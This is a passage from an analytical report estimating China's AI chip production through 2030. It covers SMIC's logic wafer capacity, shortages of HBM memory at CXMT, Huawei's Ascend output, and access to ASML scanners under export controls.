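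At the 70% yield Morgan Stanley expected for 2027, even 18,000 wafers a month would give SMIC 11.8 million good dies a year, assuming 78 dies per wafer. That is enough for 5.9 million 910Cs before packaging losses. At the extract's price of 110,000 yuan each, they would be worth about 650 billion yuan, almost five times the bank's revenue forecast. So the bank either didn't expect SMIC to reach 18,000 wafers a month or assumed lower yields or prices than the extract suggests. At a 30% yield, the same wafers would make only 2.5 million 910Cs.

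The bank soon raised its forecasts. According to Investing.com's *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* (2025), it expected capacity at 7 nm and below to grow from 22,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 42,000 in 2026. These figures include phone chips, so they don't directly replace the 18,000. The bank also raised its 2027 revenue forecast by about a third, to 180 billion yuan. If AI wafers rose in proportion, the new ceiling would be about 24,000.

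By 2026 Morgan Stanley no longer expected a severe shortage at the end of the decade. Early that year it expected foundry capacity to meet China's "core sovereignty needs" around 2028 and the country to be 76% self-sufficient in AI chips by 2030, according to gmt8press' *China's wafer foundry capacity and chip supply will meet core sovereignty needs*. In April, Morgan Stanley's *China's AI Accelerators* raised the 2030 figure to 86%. In the presentation *Build for Future AI Infrastructure*, the bank's analysts Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026) list chip capacity as the limit on AI growth in China and energy as the limit in the US. They still expect advanced fabs to support $58 billion of AI chip revenue in China's $67 billion market in 2030.

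That revenue would require few wafers. The bank's April report prices an Ascend 950PR at about $8,600 and assumes 116 dies per wafer, a 30% yield and two dies per chip. On those assumptions, $58 billion equals 6.8 million accelerators, which would require about 32,000 wspm. The bank's high self-sufficiency figure therefore depends heavily on its low forecast of demand. Bernstein expects Chinese demand to reach $88 billion as early as 2028, and $58 billion of supply would leave about a third of that unmet.

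### How many advanced wafers China makes now

Nikkei's sources put China's advanced output at fewer than 20,000 wafers in February 2026, while Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity at 45,000 a month for the end of 2025. Nikkei's figure covers the whole country and a slightly wider range of nodes, so the gap would be at least as wide if both figures covered the same companies and nodes.

Timing explains part of the difference. Wafers that SMIC finished in early 2026 had entered the fab about six months earlier. If capacity was already growing by a third a year, the rate SemiAnalysis expects after 2025, it was about 39,000 in mid-2025, which is still twice Nikkei's figure.

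Idle capacity is unlikely to explain the rest of the gap. 华泰研究 (2026), the research arm of the brokerage Huatai, reports that SMIC used 95.7% of its capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, which left capacity for at most about 21,000 wafers a month (at 300 mm) idle across all nodes. Even with the timing effect, idle capacity could close the gap only if SMIC's older lines ran completely full while about half of its 7 nm capacity stood idle.

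More likely, the two figures measure different things. SMIC calculates utilisation from its own estimate of capacity, which may leave out machines that don't yet form a working line. Allen described a similar gap at the end of 2024 between SMIC's scanners and its complete lines. SemiAnalysis may be counting equipment that will eventually make wafers, while Nikkei's sources count the wafers produced. Morgan Stanley's 22,000 for 2025 supports the lower figure, though the bank may have relied on the same industry sources.

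If Morgan Stanley's lower figure of 42,000 for 2026 is right, SMIC could be about a year behind SemiAnalysis's estimates, which put its capacity near that level at the end of 2025. A year's delay would matter a great deal for supply in 2027 but much less for 2030, unless its cause also slows later growth.

### Signs of shortage in 2026

Designers want more 7 nm wafers than they can get. Liang and Li, who counted 15 chipmakers competing for SMIC's capacity in July, consider that capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. Cambricon, one of Huawei's largest rivals for those wafers, planned to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Morgan Stanley expected a lack of foundry capacity to limit shipments of one of Cambricon's chips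 that year, but still forecast that the company's revenue would more than triple.

Some designers are avoiding the wait for SMIC's most advanced wafers. MetaX uses SMIC's older N+1 process, and Iluvatar orders chips from TSMC that comply with the export controls. Huawei can do neither for its best accelerators. It aimed to make about 750,000 950PR chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* forecast that this would fall short of demand, and the chip's price had reportedly risen by about 20%.

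SMIC's results are weaker evidence of scarcity at 7 nm than they look. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) reports that utilisation rose to 97.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue per wafer was about 11% higher than a year earlier, though the article cautions that a change in product mix can cause this without any price rise. SMIC did raise some prices, but 华泰研究 links the early 2026 increases to specialty memory and power chips, which don't need advanced nodes.

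High utilisation and rising prices show that demand is strong relative to supply, but not how large the supply is. A 7 nm line with 20,000 wspm and one with 45,000 could both run at 97% utilisation. SMIC doesn't publish its capacity by node, and its 7 nm lines are too small to have much effect on the company's average utilisation. They would make up about 4% of its third-quarter capacity at 20,000 wspm and about 9% at 45,000.

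The change in total capacity is a little more informative. In the third quarter, SMIC's total rose by about 20,000 wafers a month at 200 mm, equivalent to 9,000 at 300 mm. Unless SMIC also closed or converted older lines, it can't have added more than that at 7 nm. At this pace, SMIC could meet SemiAnalysis's forecast of 15,000 extra advanced wafers in 2026, but only if advanced nodes got a large share of the new capacity.

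Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said on 13 November that the supply chain for AI chips would stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Ma reports that Zhao also said the industry expects a severe capacity crunch in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. Memory supply might then catch up with demand, while computing chips might remain scarce. Zhao was describing AI-related chips in general, not SMIC's 7 nm lines. A foundry that is raising prices also benefits if its customers expect a shortage.

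Zhao's remark about equipment may matter more for 2030. Some of SMIC's orders now take over 24 months to arrive. A machine ordered in November 2026 with that delay would reach the fab at the end of 2028. Even if SMIC could install it immediately, the first accelerators from its wafers would not be ready until the second half of 2029. SMIC has already stockpiled some key tools, and Zhao did not say which tools take that long to arrive. If they include tools that 7 nm lines need, SMIC's advanced capacity in 2028 will depend largely on orders it has already placed.

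### Eight months from wafer to accelerator

The eight months come from JPMorgan, which estimated that SMIC needs six months to finish a wafer of Ascend dies and two more for packaging and assembly. 3dtested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* compares this with four to five months at TSMC: 90 to 100 days for a 7 nm-class wafer and 30 to 60 days for advanced packaging. Tom's Hardware's later comparison of eight months with three probably leaves out TSMC's packaging. 3dtested's article suggests that SMIC may be slower because it has fewer of the best scanners or runs its fab less efficiently. Multipatterning alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, since TSMC's first 7 nm processes also used only DUV and were still faster.

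While capacity is growing, a longer lag makes a year-end figure overstate the year's output by more. With an eight-month lag, accelerators finished in 2027 come from wafers started between May 2026 and April 2027, when capacity was well below its level at the end of 2027. If capacity grows smoothly by a factor *g* each year and the lag is *L* years, the wafers behind a year's accelerators are this share of year-end capacity multiplied by 12:

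> share = *g*^(−*L*) × (1 − 1/*g*) ÷ ln *g*

| Growth in capacity per year | No lag | Five months | Eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One third | 87% | 77% | 72% |
| Doubling | 72% | 54% | 45% |

SemiAnalysis forecasts capacity of 80,000 wspm at the end of 2027, equivalent to 960,000 wafers over a full year. At the growth rate it expects, the chips finished in 2027 would come from only about 690,000 wafers, or 57,000 a month, and some of those would be used for phone chips. The gap is larger for the government's reported 2030 target because capacity would have to double every year. Even if China reached 520,000 wspm by December 2030, the chips finished that year would come from about 236,000 wafers a month, and the rest of the capacity would not yield accelerators until 2031.

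### How earlier low forecasts have done

The best-known low forecast came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That looks far too low compared with what Huawei shipped. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 Ascends for 2025, and the bank Mizuho expected more than 700,000, according to Wccftech's *Huawei will likely sell over 700,000 units of its Ascend 910*.

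But most of those chips could have contained dies from Huawei's TSMC stock, so the shipments don't establish that Kessler underestimated Chinese fabs. The number of dies made in China is a fairer test. JPMorgan put this at 600,000 to 650,000 for Huawei in 2025, counting each as 700 mm². If each 910C uses two dies and a quarter of packages fail, those dies would make 225,000 to 245,000 accelerators, only slightly more than Kessler's limit.

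If SemiAnalysis's figures are right, Kessler was badly wrong even about domestic production. According to 3dtested, SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could get as many as 1.2 million dies in the fourth quarter of 2025 alone, enough for 450,000 910Cs on the same assumptions. Morgan Stanley's forecast falls between these extremes, although its wafer forecast was one of the lowest. At its 30% yield, 7,000 wafers a month would give about 2 million good dies a year, three times JPMorgan's figure. Without a count of SMIC's dies, nobody can tell how accurate Kessler was about Chinese manufacturing.

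The forecasts for 2026 should be easier to judge because fewer TSMC dies remain, and JPMorgan's already looks too low. It expected Huawei to get 800,000 to 850,000 domestic dies that year. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.07 million Ascend 950s would require 2.1 million of the newer 400 mm² dies. These have the same total area as 1.2 million of the dies JPMorgan was counting, which is almost 50% more than it forecast, and this excludes any 910C dies that SMIC made.

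## Forecasts that memory will limit finished accelerators

Some forecasters expect a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than of logic wafers, to limit how many AI chips China makes in the next few years. Epoch AI, the researcher Erich Grunewald, and Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis all reached this conclusion for 2026. If they are right, whether SMIC starts 20,000 or 45,000 advanced wafers a month will make little difference to the number of finished chips until about 2028. Epoch AI estimates that memory made in China could support only about 240,000 Huawei accelerators in 2026 and about 1 million H100e in 2028. In its optimistic scenario, memory could support 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, and logic wafers could then become the limit again.

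### The case for a memory shortage

An HBM stack usually contains eight or more dies of DRAM, the working memory used in computers and phones. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks and a 950DT needs four. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the world's HBM, and the US has restricted their sales of advanced HBM to China since December 2024.

Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could supply 5 million 910Cs in 2026, which would need about 40 million HBM stacks. In September 2025 they expected China's main memory maker to produce only about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators. With stockpiles of foreign HBM nearly gone, they forecast that Huawei's output would fall from 805,000 accelerators in 2025 to about 300,000. They also noted that Chinese trade negotiators had asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or access to TSMC.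 That suggests memory was the more urgent problem, though the negotiators may just have asked for what they thought they could get.

Huawei's output doesn't seem to have fallen. Epoch AI puts it at 1.5 million accelerators for 2026, but half of those are 950PRs, which apparently contain no HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed memory slower than HBM as unsuitable for leading language models. The other 750,000 are slightly fewer than the 2025 total, and about two-thirds of them rely on foreign memory. So the 2025 forecast was probably right that Chinese HBM would be scarce, but it underestimated how many accelerators Huawei could make without it.

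Rising prices also suggest a memory shortage. According to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), Huawei raised its quoted price for a 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar raised their prices by similar amounts, and Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM. The 950PR, which has the same compute die as the 950DT, sells for a little over 80,000 yuan. Memory probably accounts for most of the difference, although Huawei can also charge more for the 950DT because it is more useful.

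Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* that in early December Huawei went further and asked prospective customers for its next chip, the 960DT, to supply their own HBM. This is better evidence of a memory shortage than the prices, because a company with enough memory would have no reason to ask.

It still doesn't prove that Huawei has logic dies to spare. Memory and wafers can be scarce at the same time, and the 15 chipmakers competing for SMIC's 7 nm capacity evidently want more wafers. Different companies can also face different shortages. One designer may have memory but no wafers, while Huawei may have dies in storage but no memory to package with them.

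### How much HBM Chinese firms can make

Most Chinese HBM would come from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM maker. CXMT has enough DRAM capacity, but at the end of 2025 it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expect its total capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, not far below Micron's, and 500,000 by the end of 2028. Citrini Research also forecasts 350,000 for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

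CXMT has a financial reason to convert production lines to HBM slowly. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and ordinary DRAM currently earns higher margins. The company made an operating margin of about 70% in the first quarter of 2026 with almost no HBM sales, and its stock-market prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the government will push CXMT to convert more lines. If officials push less hard, or memory prices stay high enough to make CXMT resist, the forecast of 100,000 for 2028 will be too high.

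CXMT also loses most of its HBM output to defects. Wang and colleagues put its yield for eight-layer HBM3 at about 35% for the DRAM dies and 70% for stacking, or 25% overall. They expect lower yields for taller stacks. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a later generation. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and reported that the chips performed more like HBM3 in tests. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield, it would get almost three times as much HBM from the same wafers.

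The second domestic source is XMC, a subsidiary of the flash-memory maker YMTC. Tom's Hardware reports that the government is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with XMC and two smaller firms, JHICC and Swaysure. YMTC is also moving into DRAM and expects to use about half of one new plant for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. These firms could matter by 2030, but forecasters expect little HBM from them before then.

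### Epoch AI's production model

Epoch AI starts with the wafer forecast by Wang and colleagues and works towards finished accelerators. In simplified form, the calculation is:

> accelerators = (CXMT's HBM wafers × Huawei's share + XMC's HBM wafers) × good stacks per wafer × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls over time because Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are expanding their own chip production. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

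| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers per month at year end | 5,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM | | 240,000 accelerators (0.12 million H100e) | | About 1 million H100e |

The result for 2026 is low largely because of timing. CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only in December, and because of the five-month lag, the accelerators finished in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. This cuts the result fourfold, as if CXMT started 90,000 HBM wafers for the year's accelerators instead of 360,000.

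Huawei's 75% share of those is 67,500 wafers, and XMC adds the equivalent of 9,000. The 240,000 accelerators are all 950DTs with four stacks each, so they contain 960,000 stacks, or about 12.5 per wafer. Each stack has eight DRAM dies, so about 100 dies from each wafer end up in a working accelerator. If a wafer holds about 500 dies and a fifth of packages fail, this agrees with the 25% yield that Wang and colleagues estimate.

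The number of accelerators also depends on which version Huawei builds. Huawei lists the 950DT with either 96 GB or 144 GB of memory, and Epoch AI assumes 96 GB because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones. The same amount of memory would be enough for only 160,000 of the 144 GB version.

Even 240,000 may be too many for 2026. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume. CXMT planned only limited production of HBM3E before the end of the year, and with a five-month lag, little of that memory could reach customers in accelerators before 2027. The 2026 estimate therefore depends mostly on older HBM3, which Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to supply steadily. The one higher estimate comes from Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring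 memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), which gives a reported plan to move about 60,000 wafers to HBM3, twice the SemiAnalysis figure. But that figure is planned capacity rather than working output, and the article doesn't fit well with CXMT's tiny HBM sales or with Downing's report.

A late start would matter less for 2028. By then Huawei's main product should be the Ascend 960, which the company expects to be twice as powerful as the 950, and so about equal to one H100. One million H100e is therefore about a million accelerators. The same chips would equal 2.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth, which matters more when a model is generating answers.

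The 2028 result also depends on better memory yields. If CXMT's HBM capacity grows evenly between the year-end figures, about 730,000 of its wafers will supply memory for the 2028 accelerators. Allowing for its smaller share, Huawei would get six or seven times as many wafers as in 2026. But Epoch AI seems to expect almost twelve times as much usable memory, judging by its estimate of what it would cost to smuggle ten times Huawei's domestic supply. Each wafer would then have to provide 1.6 to 1.9 times as much usable memory as in 2026. If yields stayed at 25%, Huawei's output in 2028 would probably be closer to 600,000 H100e.

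### The assumptions behind the 2030 figure

For 2030, Epoch AI replaces its model with a rough calculation. It assumes that Chinese firms together have capacity for 2 million DRAM wafers a month at the end of the year and use 30% of it for HBM. That is 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times the figure for the end of 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications, and that each 980 has 384 GB of memory. If performance keeps doubling with each generation, a 980 would equal about four H100s. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei could make 3 to 4.5 million accelerators, or 12 to 18 million H100e.

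This is at least twelve times the estimate for 2028. Most of the growth comes from extra wafers, with HBM capacity growing by a factor of 5.5 between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. The other large change is that each gigabyte supports almost three times as much compute, because the 2028 estimate implies about 270 GB of memory per H100e, while the assumed 980 has only 95 GB per H100e. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 15.

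The scenario's result scales in proportion to these inputs:

| Change to the 2030 scenario | Huawei's output in H100e |
|---|---|
| None | 12 to 18 million |
| 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month, not 2 million | 8 to 13 million |
| CXMT's HBM capacity only, at ten times its end-2026 level | 6 to 9 million |
| As much memory per H100e as a 96 GB 950DT | 6 to 9 million |
| As much memory per H100e as in the 2028 estimate | 4 to 6 million |
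| 1.4 million DRAM wafers and the 2028 memory ratio | 3 to 4 million |

The 1.4 million figure comes from other estimates, cited by Epoch AI, of China's total DRAM capacity in 2030. Epoch AI also considers a tenfold increase in CXMT's HBM capacity reasonable. A central estimate of 4 to 9 million H100e for what Chinese memory could support is therefore easier to defend than one of 12 to 18 million, although better yields than Epoch AI assumes would raise it. Huawei's share could also fall below 65%, which would reduce Huawei's output without reducing China's.

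### Ways round the limit

Huawei has mainly dealt with the shortage by using up old stock. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese firms obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of these in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the US controls.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 10.4 million stacks, or 80% of the 13 million. It then subtracts about 7.6 million for the 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, assuming that a fifth of packages failed. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use them all in 2026. Memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs, which brings the 2026 total to 430,000.

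The stockpile is mostly HBM2E in 16 GB stacks, while the 950DT needs faster stacks of at least 24 GB. To use the stockpile, Huawei has to keep making the older 910C, whose larger dies provide about half as much compute per logic wafer as the 950DT's under the earlier assumptions. Leftover dies from TSMC may reduce the number SMIC has to make. Once the stacks run out, Huawei can't buy more unless the controls change.

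Smuggling could continue for longer. Wang and colleagues describe Chinese companies buying HBM through foreign offices or partners in third countries. Some intermediaries put the memory in partly assembled modules that they can legally ship to China, where firms remove it and mount it beside Chinese processors. Reuters reports that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Removing and repackaging the memory must add to that cost and damage some stacks, and buyers could lose their suppliers at any time.

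Nobody knows how much smuggled HBM reaches China. Epoch AI made an estimate by treating unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, as sales of smuggled HBM. It assumed a price of $15 per GB and assigned 80% of the memory to Huawei, which would be enough for 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative. In 2025, Patel and colleagues thought that this trade through the two companies had stopped, but that other channels might exist.

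If Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, it could make about 11 million H100e instead of 1 million. But Epoch AI calculates that the memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per GB, and considers such a flow implausible. It would also require a large part of the world's HBM at a time when other buyers are short of it. Relaxing the HBM controls, however, could raise Chinese output faster than any new factory.

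Huawei can also avoid HBM. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of DRAM that CXMT already makes in large quantities. Epoch AI points out that in an image that appears to show the chip, the memory is too far from the compute dies to be HBM. But Huawei calls the memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as a kind of HBM. CXMT may have made a custom design that falls between LPDDR and HBM. Either way, the supply seems large enough for 750,000 chips in 2026, more than three times the number of 950DTs that Chinese HBM could support.

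Huawei gave up bandwidth in the 950PR, which has as much memory as a 910C but can read it at only half the speed. This makes it a poor replacement for the 950DT when a model is generating answers. The slower speed matters less in prefill, when a model processes the whole prompt at once and does many calculations for each byte it reads. Epoch AI sees no sign of another chip like the 950PR in Huawei's roadmap to 2029, though Huawei could change its plans in a severe shortage.

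Huawei is also trying to get more bandwidth from the memory its suppliers can make. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes a design with twice the data-pin density of the Korean companies' current products. Peddie reports that its interface is 4,096 bits wide, twice the width of HBM4's. A wider interface can compensate for slower DRAM, but it doesn't give Huawei more DRAM. The design also depends on bonding five layers of whole wafers, and one bad layer can ruin a stack, so poor yields could make the shortage worse.

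### Grunewald's estimate for 2026

Grunewald forecast that in 2026 China would acquire, from all sources, AI compute equivalent to about 320,000 of Nvidia's recent B300 chips. His 90% confidence interval ran from 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legal imports of Nvidia's H200 to provide about 60% of the total, Ascends made in China about 25%, and smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad the rest. Like SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI, he thought that China made plenty of logic dies but lacked the HBM to package with them. He expected domestic output to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 as CXMT made more HBM.

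A quarter of 320,000 is 80,000 B300-equivalents. That is about 180,000 to 200,000 H100e if the chips are compared on 8-bit arithmetic, or about 270,000 if they are first converted into Ascend 950s on 4-bit arithmetic. Both are less than a third of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei in 2026. The 950PRs account for about 380,000 of Epoch AI's total and the 910Cs for about 330,000, so the gap probably comes from different views of non-HBM memory and foreign stocks. The two forecasts are compatible on the 950DTs made with Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI puts at only 120,000 H100e.

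The agreement among the three forecasts is weaker evidence for a memory limit than it seems, because Epoch AI takes its wafer figures and stockpile size from SemiAnalysis. The reports of higher prices and of Huawei's request to its customers are more independent evidence.

### When logic wafers could become the limit again

Logic becomes the limit once China has enough memory for every good logic die. At the yields in the worked example, a logic wafer provides enough dies for about 21 Ascend 950s. In Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, an HBM wafer provides memory for only about three 950DTs, so China needs roughly seven HBM wafers for each logic wafer. CXMT's 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 would supply enough memory for only about 4,400 logic wafers a month. Even Nikkei's low figure for China's advanced output is several times that, though phones and the 950PR use some of that output.

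Whether memory still limits accelerator output at the end of 2028 depends mainly on memory yield. At today's yield of 25%, 100,000 HBM wafers a month would supply enough memory for about 15,000 logic wafers. At SK Hynix's 70%, they would supply enough for about 41,000, nearly all the advanced capacity that Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to have in 2026. If SMIC expands slowly and CXMT's yields improve quickly, logic could become scarcer than memory in 2028 or 2029. That would fit the view of SMIC's Zhao Haijun that memory supply may recover in 2028, before the supply of computing chips does.

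Designers can also bring the change forward by putting more logic beside each gigabyte of memory. Choosing a 96 GB 950DT over the 144 GB version already raises the number of logic dies per gigabyte by half. Epoch AI notes that going further could move the bottleneck to SMIC. The 12 to 18 million H100e in its 2030 scenario would take about 77,000 to 115,000 logic wafers a month at the same yields, if Huawei's chips deliver 20% more compute per square millimetre than the 950, in line with the expected density gain from SMIC's next process. SMIC would have to keep growing as fast as SemiAnalysis expects through 2027 and then give most of its advanced wafers to Huawei's accelerators.

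## Whether Chinese fabs can keep adding and maintaining foreign scanners

China's advanced fabs print their finest layers on immersion scanners from ASML, so their capacity in 2030 depends on how many more of these machines they can get and how long the existing ones keep working. China probably has enough already for the 80,000 advanced wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecasts for SMIC in 2027. But many of the machines are in memory fabs or in fabs that make older types of chip, and all of them need maintenance, much of it from ASML. In December 2026 the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, a bill that could cut off both sales and maintenance. On the assumptions set out below, capacity could grow from 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to about 140,000 by the end of 2030 if imports continue, or shrink to about 30,000 if the scanners lose a fifth of their output each year from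 2028.

### What China could still buy in 2026

The Dutch government has banned exports of EUV machines to China since 2019 and limited exports of some DUV machines since 2023, but Chinese firms have kept buying immersion scanners. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, puts ASML's 2024 sales to China at nearly $12 billion, more than a third of its revenue. China's share was nearly a third in 2025, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). ASML has told investors to expect about 20% in 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

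China's falling share of ASML's sales probably exaggerates the decline. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that a ban could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales. If that figure covers one year, ASML's Chinese sales have fallen by only about a quarter since 2024, and its sales elsewhere have grown. Neither total shows how many immersion scanners China is getting, because both presumably include other machines, spare parts and service.

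Chinese firms can keep buying foreign chipmaking machines largely because the controls depend on who the buyer is and what it plans to make. The US Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, has covered Huawei since 2019, SMIC since 2020 and the memory maker YMTC since 2022. But Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that officials have to assess each subsidiary or affiliate case by case and can approve licences. A new subsidiary, or a joint venture under another name, may therefore be able to buy machines before officials restrict it. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, says Beijing easily gets round these restrictions by using front companies (*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Baumgartner's office). Ricketts gives no figures, and as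 a sponsor he has reason to stress the problem.

Controls on individual plants have a similar weakness. A company can buy a scanner for a fab that makes older chips and later move it to an advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* lists this among the practices that lawmakers want to stop. The company can also leave the scanner in place and upgrade the fab. Hua Hong may be doing this at Fab 6 in Shanghai, which would already have had immersion scanners for its 22 nm and 28 nm chips.

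The US, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed in January 2023 to restrict some lithography tools. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, the Dutch did not extend their controls to advanced immersion scanners and inspection tools until September 2024, and Chinese chipmakers stockpiled equipment in the meantime. The large purchases of 2024 are therefore a poor basis for estimating purchases in a normal year.

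### Upgrading older machines

The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines. This is possible because the best older immersion scanners have the same wavelength and aperture as newer ones, so they can print lines just as fine. The newer models are mainly faster and have better overlay, which is how accurately the machine places one pass on top of another. Overlay matters most in multipatterning. A fab can make an older scanner more useful at 7 nm by improving the parts that measure and move the wafer, or the software that corrects their errors.

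The US tried to obstruct these upgrades in December 2024 by restricting licences for software that could unlock settings useful for multipatterning. Fedasiuk and Torres call the rule a meaningful speed bump, but they cite reports that Chinese engineers kept building their own tools for making 7 nm chips on ASML's older equipment. They don't say how many scanners Chinese fabs have upgraded or how well those scanners perform.

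Upgrades let more of China's existing scanners work on advanced chips but don't add to the number of scanners. They also undermine any export control based on overlay, since a scanner that falls short of the limit when ASML ships it may exceed the limit a year later. Fedasiuk and Torres want regulators to set technical thresholds that also cover machines a buyer could refurbish for advanced work. The MATCH Act takes the simpler approach of covering every immersion scanner, whatever its overlay.

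### How many wafers the scanners could process

In AEI's report, Fedasiuk and Torres give the most explicit estimate of what China's scanners could do. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, including 129 immersion machines. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of immersion sales, so Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that they bought about 90 machines that year, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Most belong to ASML's NXT:1980Fi class, which prints 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At that speed, each machine could in theory make at most 2.4 million passes (exposures of a whole wafer) a year. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the 90 machines could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafer starts, presumably per year.

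The 2.4 million figure assumes that a scanner prints 275 wafers an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year. No fab can do that, because scanners stop for maintenance, calibration and mask changes, and sit idle when another step delays the wafers. The figure is still useful as an upper limit, at least for machines at the slower end of the class.

Even at this limit, the "several million" figure requires assuming that other machines do some of the lithography. Fedasiuk and Torres write that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a fab without EUV must print the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. If the 80 steps count each layer once, each wafer needs 92 to 116 passes. The 90 machines can make 216 million passes a year, enough for 1.9 to 2.3 million wafers if immersion scanners do all the work.

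But fabs usually print the coarser layers on cheaper dry scanners, which brings the total back up. If the immersion machines printed only the dozen critical layers, each wafer would need 24 to 48 immersion passes, and the same 90 machines could process 4.5 to 9 million wafers. The real split is somewhere in between, so "several million" is a reasonable theoretical maximum.

It is far too high as an estimate of China's advanced output, even though the 90 machines are only one year's purchases. Even 1.9 million wafers a year is about 155,000 a month, roughly eight times the output that Nikkei's sources described in early 2026 and more than three times SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025.

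Much of the difference must come from scanners used for other work. DRAM makers and 28 nm logic fabs also use immersion scanners for their finest layers, and CXMT alone must have many. Some scanners may also be unused until other equipment arrives, as Allen's sources said was the case at SMIC at the end of 2024.

Fedasiuk and Torres also say that China's existing fleet can almost certainly print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei wants in 2026. They are right. With 80 dies of the 910C's size on each wafer and a yield of 22%, Huawei would need about 7,600 wafers a month, which would take a small part of the 90 machines' time. Scanners evidently did not limit Ascend production in 2026, but they could still limit a fivefold or tenfold expansion.

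Forecasters rarely publish how many wafers each scanner can support, but the ratio can be estimated from AEI's inputs. At 104 passes per wafer, the middle of the range, a scanner making 1.2 million passes a year would support about 960 wafer starts per month (wspm), or roughly 1,000. This assumes that scanners achieve half of their theoretical maximum. At the full maximum, each would support about 1,900 wspm. If dry scanners printed everything except the critical layers, the ratio would be about 2,800 even at half the maximum. An estimate of 1,000 is therefore conservative, unless Chinese fabs lose more than half of their scanner time.

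At this ratio, 60,000 wspm takes about 60 scanners, two-thirds of what China bought in 2024.

### What servicing supplies

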